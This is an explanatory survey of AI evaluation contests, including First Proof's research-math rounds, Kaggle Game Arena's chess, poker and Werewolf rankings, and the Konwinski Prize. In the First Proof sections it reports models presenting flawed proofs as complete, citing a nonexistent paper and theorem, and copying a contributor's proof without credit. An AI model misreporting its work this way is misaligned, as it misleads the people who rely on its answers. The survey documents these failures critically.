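The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has stricter rules for reporting results than the IMO, though it relies on companies to declare their tools. IOAI's *AI Model Track* required organizations to register between June 1 and July 27, 2026, before the August contest, and places all models on one leaderboard. Each model had six hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Companies ran their own models, but IOAI scored the solutions on Kaggle in a fixed environment.

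A company could enter up to three models. It might still advertise only the best of them, but readers could see the others on the leaderboard. Each model beyond a free allowance of one, or two for sponsors, cost €25,000, which discourages companies from entering many versions. Less reassuringly, each company could nominate a member of the track's jury, although the olympiad's own jury and board had to approve the choice.

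Programming contests avoid arguments over partial credit because a computer scores the entries. At the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, an OpenAI model spent ten hours on the same optimization problem as the human finalists. It came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, and OpenAI has since won at AtCoder.

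## First Proof and its two rounds of unpublished research problems

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians ran into in their own research, solved, and had not yet published. These are quite different from olympiad problems, which are meant to take a student an hour or two. In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems online and let anyone try them for about a week. In the second round, which ended in June, they ran every system themselves and had experts referee the proofs.

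### The February experiment

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish solving a problem from looking up its solution. AI systems had become very good at searching the literature, so they chose problems whose solutions, as far as they knew, had never appeared online or in a talk. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, and most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a main theorem. The organizers posted the problems on February 5 with encrypted solutions, which they unlocked late on February 13. They did not consider the set a benchmark because it had only ten problems and no marking scheme.

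Around the time of the release, the organizers tried the problems on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. One prompt asked for a complete and rigorous answer, and a second also told the model not to search the web. According to *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026), the organizers got confident proofs of all ten problems, but only the proofs of Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

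Some of the other answers avoided the difficulty. Problem 3 was to find a random process that settles into a particular distribution without using the formula for that distribution in its steps. The models' best answer was a standard method that works for any distribution and uses that formula. On Problem 5, one run cited a paper that does not exist.

Even the two correct proofs were weaker evidence than they seemed. Problem 9 is a variant of a theorem its contributor had published in 2024. Tamara Kolda, who contributed Problem 10, found the model's solution better than her own because it needed less computation, but then traced its main idea to an existing paper that the model had not cited. Martin Hairer, who contributed Problem 1, had also once posted a short sketch of its proof on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof. The organizers had tried to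 screen out problems with published answers, so these cases show how hard it is to be sure a research problem is new.

### What OpenAI and Google submitted

OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) lowered the number to five (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), because the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced the company that its proof of Problem 2 was wrong.

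Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. They emailed the proofs to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, so the official solutions could not have helped. At least two academic mathematicians assessed each problem, though some had ties to Google. The assessors agreed on every problem except Problem 8, where five of seven accepted the proof. According to Google, all seven understood the mathematics similarly but disagreed about whether a sketchy step was good enough.

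The score of six counts every problem solved in at least one of two runs, which used different versions of the underlying model. One version solved four problems and the other five. Neither offered a proof for the remaining four problems, so the experts had fewer wrong proofs to read.

Aletheia's two attempts at Problem 7 show why these proofs need specialist readers. One was correct, but the other assumed that when one space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic, a number describing the space, is double that of the space it covers. This is true of finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error highly concealed. To test whether an AI checker could identify it, the paper had to cut the proof down to the faulty argument and spell out an assumption that specialists take for granted.

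Google and OpenAI together had probable solutions to eight of the ten problems. Outside the companies, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed solutions to Problems 3 and 10, subject to further checks, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*.

### Why the February scores were hard to compare

The rules prohibited human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some problems, they also picked the best of a few attempts by hand. OpenAI disclosed all this and conceded that the process was not a controlled evaluation. Howlett reports that several other entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between people and models.

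Picking the best attempt can matter a great deal even if nobody contributes a mathematical idea. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

An expert who can recognize the correct proof therefore raises the model's success rate from 10% to 65%. Feng and colleagues thought the rules did not forbid this, although they said it offered "a potentially huge performance advantage". They had Aletheia generate its proofs without human help, but used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem.

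Google's six and OpenAI's five are not comparable with each other, or with the two correct proofs from the organizers' trial, because the entries differed in the model, the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the judges. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked in Howlett's article how anyone could separate the human share of such work from the AI's.

### How the organizers ran the second round

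*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. Mathematicians submitted new problems with proofs of up to eight pages, and an expert checked each proof. Contributors had to write down in advance how novel and difficult they thought their problem was. They could not work for an AI company while contributing to the project, and they could discuss their problem with an AI system only if the provider kept no data.

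In April, contributors tried the candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. This led the organizers to drop two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems. The organizers left out the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro because it was available only with data retention.

Only systems built on publicly available models could enter, and their developers had to let First Proof publish the code and logs. According to Castelvecchi, these rules excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, while academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton entered harnesses that called existing models many times.

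The organizers ran each system on a cloud computer they controlled. Each system had 24 hours to attempt all ten problems, once each, with no human help and no limit on computing costs. The systems could search for papers online. The problems passed through the AI companies' servers, as in ARC Prize's tests of closed models, but First Proof needed the problems only once and published them about ten days later.

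OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT and had the organizers use the highest reasoning setting. The prompt told the model to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have made it less likely to report failure. On Problem 5, for instance, ChatGPT presented a flawed proof as complete, while the UCLA and Princeton systems reported gaps in theirs.

### What counted as a correct proof

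Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs, with two or three reading each one. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the organizers then settled on a single verdict for each. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

A flawed proof passed if referees judged that it needed only minor revisions, not major ones. To decide, they had to ask whether they would trust a specialist to repair the error without checking the repair themselves. A correct proof could not be rated below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

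A pass was therefore easier to get than acceptance by a journal. Three systems passed Problem 2, a geometric question about Möbius bands, by adapting an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil, the ETH Zurich and Aarhus system, followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its labels without citing it. The organizers say they would have flagged such a paper for plagiarism if a human had written it. One referee, evidently Schwartz, was shocked that the UCLA system's references omitted the earlier paper, but the proof still passed.

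Referees also had to judge how much of an answer was enough. In Problem 3, some weights add up to 1, and each weight counts with probability *p*, independently of the others. The question is for which values of *p* the total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. The value 0.4 fails, for example. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more of them count, and the chance of that is

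3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

Mathematicians suspect that the property holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but the contributors had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find their method, but it proved the property for fractions of the form 1/*k* and for 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The 2/*k* result appears to be new. All three referees passed ProofCouncil's answer. The Princeton system proved only the 1/*k* case, which other mathematicians had already published, and added a false conjecture. The referees rejected its answer.

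### The June results

ProofCouncil had the best score, with six passes out of ten:

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

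Seven of the ten problems had at least one system pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this 70% is a combined result, not the score of any single system. The survey discloses a conflict of interest, since nine of its authors helped develop the UCLA system or led the project.

ProofCouncil's row adds up to only nine because errors on OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to Problem 6. ChatGPT's answer to that problem, which came from a separate retry, was essentially flawless, and the organizers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too. First Proof's later announcements seem to credit ProofCouncil with seven, but its actual score was six.

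Castelvecchi places the UCLA system second and ChatGPT third, but both passed the same five problems, and the UCLA system cost about 41 times as much to run. Momus's low score is hard to interpret because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four calls to the model. The selection of problems may also have lowered its score, since its main model was among those that had already failed on all ten.

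ProofCouncil's greatest success was Problem 5, which concerns an equation for a randomly fluctuating curve with fixed ends that gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the curve can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Standard methods don't work well because the push is concentrated at a single height. ProofCouncil first bounded the push's total effect by adding up its contributions over short time intervals. It then compared the equation with a simpler one that has no push, and showed that any event with zero probability in the simpler equation's equilibrium also has zero probability in equilibrium for the original equation. It follows that there is at most one equilibrium.

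All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. It differed from the contributors' own proof, which had taken them four to five weeks, and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. The run cost $313. ChatGPT failed on the same problem because it cited a theorem as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The organizers note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

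No system came close to solving Problem 4. Larry Guth had asked for a proof that the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes must satisfy certain limits if one box can be mapped onto the other without enlarging any two-dimensional area. ChatGPT deduced the answer from a nearly identical theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The UCLA system proved a weaker statement. ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated clearly that its proof was incomplete.

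The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken about two weeks of part-time work. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious effort by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

### What the second design fixed, and what it didn't

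The second round removed most of the doubts about human help. Each system had one attempt per problem (apart from the retry on Problem 6), and its developers could not choose among several proofs or withhold a bad result. Referees also judged the proofs blind against a written standard, replacing the companies' own assessments.

Refereeing took a lot of expert time. The referees met at Harvard for two days and wrote at least 78 reports on 39 proofs. A wrong proof can take longer to assess than a correct one. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil's proof relied on a key fact that it wrongly attributed to the literature, and the referees spent a long time working out whether anyone could prove it. ChatGPT's proofs cost about $12 each to generate, so the main expense of such a test is now having experts check the answers.

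Automatic checkers might eventually take over some of this work, and the referee reports can be used to test them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from 16 of the proofs, 13 flawed and three correct. Three correct proofs are too few to estimate reliably how often a checker would reject correct ones.

Ten problems are also too few for a precise score. ProofCouncil's result has a standard error of about 1.5 problems, so its one-problem lead over ChatGPT could easily be luck. Of the two, only ProofCouncil passed Problems 3 and 5, and only ChatGPT passed Problem 6.

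The problems were also not a random sample of research mathematics. The mathematicians who contributed them chose them and also suggested the referees. Each problem had a short human solution (a partial one for Problem 3), so it was safe to assume that an answer was within reach. Some problem statements included the answer. Problem 2, for example, was to prove that a certain minimum is √3, whereas a researcher would first have to guess the number. The organizers acknowledge that the test leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as finding good questions and inventing new concepts.

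The problems also lost their value as a held-out test once the solutions were online. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz later passed all ten. But AI models, not referees, checked nine of those proofs, and the tenth was a partial result on Problem 3. That score is not comparable to ProofCouncil's six.

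### The third round

First Proof held a third round in October 2026, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, solved nine, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. A system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling these results with June's, because the problems and the scoring had changed.

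Two of the changes respond to weaknesses in the June round. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer got a single blended grade. A wrong proof could also earn a negative score, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank, as Anthropic's entry, Siege, did on some problems.

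AI systems have meanwhile made progress on unsolved problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented results on ten long-standing open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the company's October release of results on 372 more, 63% of which OpenAI counts as fully solved.

First Proof plans a fourth round for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and frontier systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

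## Kaggle Game Arena and models that play each other

Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025. Its organizers have language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, and rank them by the results. Unlike First Proof, which needs new problems for every round, the arena has no secret problems to use up.

### Why a game needs no secret questions

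The rules of chess and millions of old games are public, but a developer can't know which positions the opponent's moves will lead to. If each player has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are 30²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁹, ways to play the first ten moves on each side.

It therefore does little harm if a company keeps a record of the games. Closed models can play through the same interfaces as ordinary customers, without the zero-retention agreements that ARC Prize requires. The test also gets harder as the opponents improve, whereas the best models have almost reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1.

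### What the organizers fix

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' technical report, describes the harness for chess. Each turn, the model receives the current position in a standard notation, a list of all the moves so far and an instruction to play its strongest move. It does not receive a list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the harness tells it only that the move was illegal and allows up to three retries. If the third retry also fails, the model loses the game.

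The organizers included both the position notation and the list of moves in the prompt because some early models had trouble reading the notation but coped well with the list. They ask for the strongest move because a model might otherwise try to play a friendly or entertaining game.

In poker, a model has 60 minutes for each action and one retry. After a second illegal action in a row, the harness checks (passes without betting) on the model's behalf if the rules allow, and otherwise folds its hand. An illegal move can therefore lose a model the whole game in chess but at most one hand in poker.

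The models use no tools, so they cannot consult a chess program. They run on each company's default settings. These are simple to apply, but one company's defaults may let a model reason for longer than another's.

### The chess event of August 2025

Game Arena opened with a three-day knockout between eight models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reports that the organizers seeded the models using preliminary test matches. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* explains that each match had up to four games and that a model needed 2.5 points to advance.

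OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 in turn, each by 4–0, according to Chessdom. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a Chess.com writer who had thought Grok 4 was by far the strongest player until the last day. Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen in the final. The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the standard of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

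A four-game knockout match is too short to identify the better player reliably. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning any game against any opponent, there are no draws, and a coin toss settles tied matches. It will win a four-game match about 65% of the time, and three matches in a row only about 27% of the time. Over 40 games, the same model would finish ahead of its opponent about 87% of the time. A knockout also ranks the losers poorly, because the second-best model might meet the best one in the first round and be eliminated.

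Game Arena's ranking is therefore based on a separate all-play-all tournament, in which every model plays every other the same number of times. Google promised more than a hundred games per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. In a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, Kaggle later gave the number as 40 or more, most of them not shown to the public. Even at 40 games per pair, eight models would play 1,120 games, compared with at most 28 in the seven matches that led to o3's victory.

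### Elo ratings and their margin of error

Game Arena expresses chess results as Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for human players. If player A's rating is *d* points higher than player B's, then

A's expected score per game = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings expect to score 0.5 each, and a player rated 400 points higher expects to score about 0.91. The organizers choose the ratings that best fit all the results at once. Only the differences matter, so they set the lowest rating to 0.

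To relate these ratings to an outside scale, the organizers also have the models play the chess program Stockfish at several strength settings. Chessdom lists estimated human-scale ratings of 1,686 for o3 and 1,395 for Grok 4 after the 2025 games. A program needs about 3,000 to enter the leading computer chess championship. With a 291-point lead, o3 has an expected score of 84% against Grok 4. If there were no draws, o3 would win all four games of a match about half the time, so its 4–0 win in the final was unsurprising given those ratings.

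The formula also gives the margin of error. Suppose that two equally strong models play 40 games without draws. The standard error of each one's average score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079,

or 7.9 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error is roughly 55 rating points. With the hundred games that Google originally promised, it would have been about 35. Draws reduce the error because they vary less than wins and losses. If half of the 40 games were drawn, it would be about 39 points.

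The 11 models in the 2026 chess ranking played an all-play-all. Each played 400 games, 40 against each opponent, half with White and half with Black. In this format, two models' games against other opponents add information about how the two compare.

### Werewolf and poker

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced two new games in February 2026, along with another livestreamed knockout, this time in poker. The technical report again bases its rankings on all-play-all results. It gives these figures for models that were available in February, so they do not cover any of the commercial models in ARC Prize's December results:

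| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | 5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1,009 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | −1.31% |
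| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

In chess, the 95% confidence intervals for the top models extend about 100 points either way. They are wide partly because DeepSeek V3.2's rating is set at zero, so luck in its games shifts every other model's rating. Gemini 3 Pro's 28-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash is well within the margin of error, but both are clearly ahead of o3.

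**Poker.** The models play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Both players start every hand with 100 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. The organizers divide play into episodes of 100 hands. Within an episode, a model sees the full history, including the opponent's cards from finished hands, so it can adapt to the opponent's habits.

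To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers play each episode twice, with the players swapping seats and cards. A model that gets strong cards the first time plays against them the second time. Researchers used this method long before language models, including in 2007, when the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played the program Polaris with mirrored cards. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275. Much of that difference probably came from the cards, and their combined gain of $395 was too close to zero to show which side had played better.

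Swapping the cards cannot remove all luck, because the players may bet differently the second time. The organizers therefore also had each pair play 20,000 hands, or 900,000 in all. GPT-5.2 came first by a clear margin and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent. Gemini 3 Pro played too cautiously. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

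**Werewolf.** Eight players receive secret roles. Two are werewolves, who choose a player to eliminate each night, and the other six side with the village. Of those six, the seer can learn another player's role each night, and the doctor can protect someone. By day, the surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote on whom to expel.

The usual rules favour the village. When the organizers had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight parts in 500 games, the village won 73% of them. The seer could announce their role at once, and the doctor could then protect them every night. The organizers stopped the doctor from protecting the same player on consecutive nights or protecting themselves, ruled that a tied vote eliminates no one, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. With these changes, the village's win rate fell to 57%.

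A simple win rate would still favor models that often get the easier roles, so the organizers calculate a separate win rate for each role. They use these rates in a mathematical game with three players. Two players each choose a model and try to outscore the other, while the third chooses roles in which the two models' win rates differ most. The solution is a mix of models and roles. A model's rating is its average performance against that mix, with 0 as break-even. Roles in which all models do about equally well therefore have little influence on the ratings.

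Gemini 3 Pro came first after about 31,500 games. Gemini 3 Flash came second, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of GPT-5.2 in third place.

### Google as organizer and competitor

Google bought Kaggle in 2017, according to Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena* (2025), and Google DeepMind staff built the tournament software for chess and poker. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, still calls Game Arena "independent" in an announcement that reports Gemini models leading in chess and Werewolf. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* puts Gemini models at the top of all the rankings, but they did not lead in poker.

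There is little sign that Google biased the games in its favour. OpenAI's models won the first chess event and led the poker ranking, where Gemini 3 Pro lost chips. Tests that Google did not run gave similar results. Doroshenko's newsletter lists a separate chess leaderboard on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,511 and GPT-5 scored 1,087. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* reports that GPT-5.2 had the highest rating among 17 models at ten-player poker tables. The model versions and formats differ, so these results are only a rough check, but they make it less likely that biased conditions produced Google's lead in chess.

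The organizers have responded to the conflict of interest mainly by publishing the harnesses, game software and prompts, along with complete records of the games and the models' explanations where available. A company that thinks the harness wrongly rejected a legal move can find the move and check. ARC Prize can't be as open about its hidden games, because publishing them would spoil the test.

Openness helps less with decisions made before the games begin. Google employees choose the games, the models and the timing of updates. Google's model developers could in principle learn about a new game before their competitors do, though there is no evidence that this has happened. The organizers also adjusted the Werewolf rules until games between copies of Gemini 3 Pro were fairly even. Testing with another company's model might have led to different rules, but it's unclear whether the adjustments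 helped Gemini. First Proof partly avoided this issue by barring people who worked for AI companies from contributing problems, and Game Arena could similarly have outsiders choose its games.

### How the field of players affects a score

Poker shows most clearly that a model's score depends on which other models enter. One player's winnings are another's losses, so the scores in the table add up to zero. GPT-5 mini accounts for about 68% of the net losses. Without it, the other models would have had far fewer chips to win, and the ranking might have been different.

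Grok 4 benefited most obviously. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the competition, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its third place reflects big wins over weak players more than steady success. GPT-5 mini finished last but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, so overall scores are a misleading guide to a match between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro.

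A related weakness of Elo ratings is that they assume a single number can describe a player's strength, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. The organizers checked the Werewolf results for loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found none in the full data, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two loops on average, so a smaller competition could easily have produced loops by chance.

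The field also changes as companies release new models and withdraw old ones. Two models from different years may never have played each other, in which case their ratings can be compared only through opponents they have in common. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also want to stop giving every pair the same number of games, because a lopsided match needs fewer games than a close one.

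### Training for the games

Nobody can prepare for every position, but a company can train its model to play chess well in general. The models have presumably seen many of the chess games available online, as The Spectator notes, and a developer could add millions more by having a model play itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human that way. After such training, a high chess rating would still reflect chess skill but would be a poor guide to other abilities. Elon Musk said before the 2025 final that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess", but outsiders could not check that or compare it with other companies' efforts.

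The organizers tested whether the 2026 ranking depended on memorized openings. They had noticed that the models always chose the Sicilian Defence, so they ran a second all-play-all in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, except that the two Gemini models at the top swapped places. Analysis with Stockfish also indicated that the models were about equal in the opening and that gaps between them emerged later. These findings make it unlikely that a few memorized lines explain the results, but they don't rule out an effect from broader training on chess, which would also help in the middle of the game.

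Adding new games is a better defence, because developers have less time to train for each one. However, the published records that let outsiders check the results will also help developers train models for the next round. The poker data alone contains 900,000 hands with the models' reasoning.

Some contests encourage this kind of preparation. The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?* describes a contest that Kaggle hosted in the summer of 2026. Teams submitted their own programs to play the trading card game, and each player had ten minutes per match. As in the ARC Prize contest, the results measure what a team can build for one task.

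### How much the harness matters

A model can lose at chess by playing badly or by breaking the rules, and the harness determines how much rule-breaking affects the result. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena's chess competition. By the 2026 ranking, the best models rarely made illegal moves. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

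Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own harness. For each game, the model wrote a program to check whether moves were legal, tested it, and revised it when it made mistakes. The finished programs prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 games. With this kind of program, Flash won 56% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model without one, across 16 two-player games, including chess. Pro won 38%. Flash itself had not changed, so a harness that checked moves could have noticeably changed Game Arena's 2025 ranking.

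The organizers keep the harness simple so that the results reflect the models' own abilities. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it may underrate a model that a company would normally use with move-checking software. The approach also varies by game. The chess prompt contains no strategic advice, while the poker prompt, which the organizers wrote with advice from professionals, instructs models to start from a theoretically optimal strategy and depart from it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

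## Contests scored on data that did not exist at the deadline

In Game Arena, the players' moves create new positions. Some other contests get new test material by closing entries and waiting for people outside the contest to produce it. The Konwinski Prize waited for new software bugs, and CAFA 5 waited for new discoveries about proteins.

### How the Konwinski Prize worked

SWE-bench is a test that takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, known as issues. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, liked SWE-bench but wondered how far its scores could be trusted. Konwinski (2024) pointed out that developers could train on the published test, and that most models had probably seen its code anyway. He offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to solve 90% of a set of new issues.

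In a SWE-bench task, a program receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The program edits the code, and the evaluator then runs the project's tests, including at least one that failed because of the fault. The fix counts if all the tests pass. Konwinski's team adapted SWE-bench's software for collecting such tasks and ran the contest on Kaggle.

Entries for the first round of the K Prize closed on March 12, 2025. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reported that 616 teams had entered and that the organizers would start collecting the test set. They planned to announce the first winners on June 11. Entrants could use only open-source code and open-weight models. Their programs ran offline on four L4 processors, the same hardware as in the second AIMO contest, with a few minutes for each issue.

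A program could also skip an issue without losing points, but a failed repair lowered its score. This makes sense for software, because a wrong repair wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose a test has 100 issues, and a correct repair earns one point while a failed one loses one point. A program that attempts all of them and repairs 10 scores 10 − 90 = −80 points. A program that attempts only the 10 it is most confident about and repairs six scores 6 − 4 = 2 points, so it wins despite repairing fewer. Under this rule, a program should attempt an issue only if its chance of success is above 50%.

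Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round and $50,000 by solving 7.5% of the issues. Konwinski called the low score a reality check on the hype about AI, according to the Ukrainian technology outlet ITC.ua. When entries closed, Konwinski had written that the team was working on the next phase and that the $1 million offer still stood.

The design leaves one small loophole. An entrant could find faults before the deadline, train a model on the repairs, report the faults afterwards and hope that the organizers select them. This would be a lot of work for a small chance of success, because GitHub has so many projects.

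### Why 7.5% is hard to compare with 75%

When Andrade won with 7.5%, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%. The gap is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation, since a score of 7.5% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points even on a test of only 100 issues. But the gap can't be used to measure contamination, because the two scores differ in too many other ways.

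SWE-bench Verified is also the easier version of SWE-bench. OpenAI created it because some of the original tasks were unreasonably hard or impossible to solve as written. The best score on the full SWE-bench was 34%, according to ITC.ua. Konwinski's team adapted the original collection method, so 34% may be the fairer comparison, and using it cuts the gap by more than half.

**Contamination.** *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* notes that many SWE-bench issues are older than the training data of the models tested on them. Some evidence suggests that this matters little. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's finding that an issue's difficulty was unrelated to when programmers had resolved it. If models had memorized repairs, they should have done better on older issues. But the original paper tested models from 2023, which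 solved only a few percent of the tasks, so its finding may not apply to the much stronger models that reached 75%. OpenAI later dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Contamination therefore probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

Companies could use their best closed models on SWE-bench, while entrants in Konwinski's contest had to use an open-weight model that fit on the contest's machine. One such model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, has scored about 30% on SWE-bench Verified when given extra computing to try several repairs. An entrant using it would have started far below 75% even on the public test.

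To repair a fault, a program may have to search thousands of files, reproduce the error, try a change and run the tests, often several times. The compute cap of a few minutes on four modest processors leaves little room for this. The best SWE-bench systems had no comparable limit.

The 7.5% figure is the share of issues solved, but the penalty could have lowered it by making programs skip issues. Suppose a program would repair 20 of 100 issues if it tried them all, but can recognize only eight of those repairs as reliable. Under the contest's rules, it should submit those eight and skip the rest. On SWE-bench, where a failed attempt scores the same as a skipped issue, it would submit everything and score 20%.

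The choice of repositories (collections of code) matters too. SWE-bench uses only 12, all in the programming language Python. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes tests on Skywork-SWE, a much larger collection of Python tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 20.2%, GPT-4.1 18.5% and o3-mini 15.9%. These closed models weren't subject to the contest's limits, yet they scored far below the best SWE-bench results. The 12 repositories may be unusually easy or unusually familiar to the models, but these figures don't show which.

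Both tests may also accept some wrong repairs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) warns that repairs on SWE-bench often pass every available test but are still incorrect. New issues do not solve this problem, because the organizers still rely on each project's tests.

Changing one condition at a time would help separate these causes. Organizers could run Andrade's program on SWE-bench Verified with the same hardware and penalty. Only contamination and the choice of tasks could then explain any difference in score. They could also run a closed model on the new issues without the time limit. Until someone does this, the 7.5% is good evidence of what open programs could reliably repair on a modest machine in early 2025, but it is a poor measure of how much contamination had inflated other scores.

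### Predicting protein functions

Biologists know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have studied the functions of only a small fraction in the laboratory. Since 2010, the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA) has tested programs that predict these functions. For its fifth round, in 2023, the organizers worked with Kaggle, which brought in far more teams than before.

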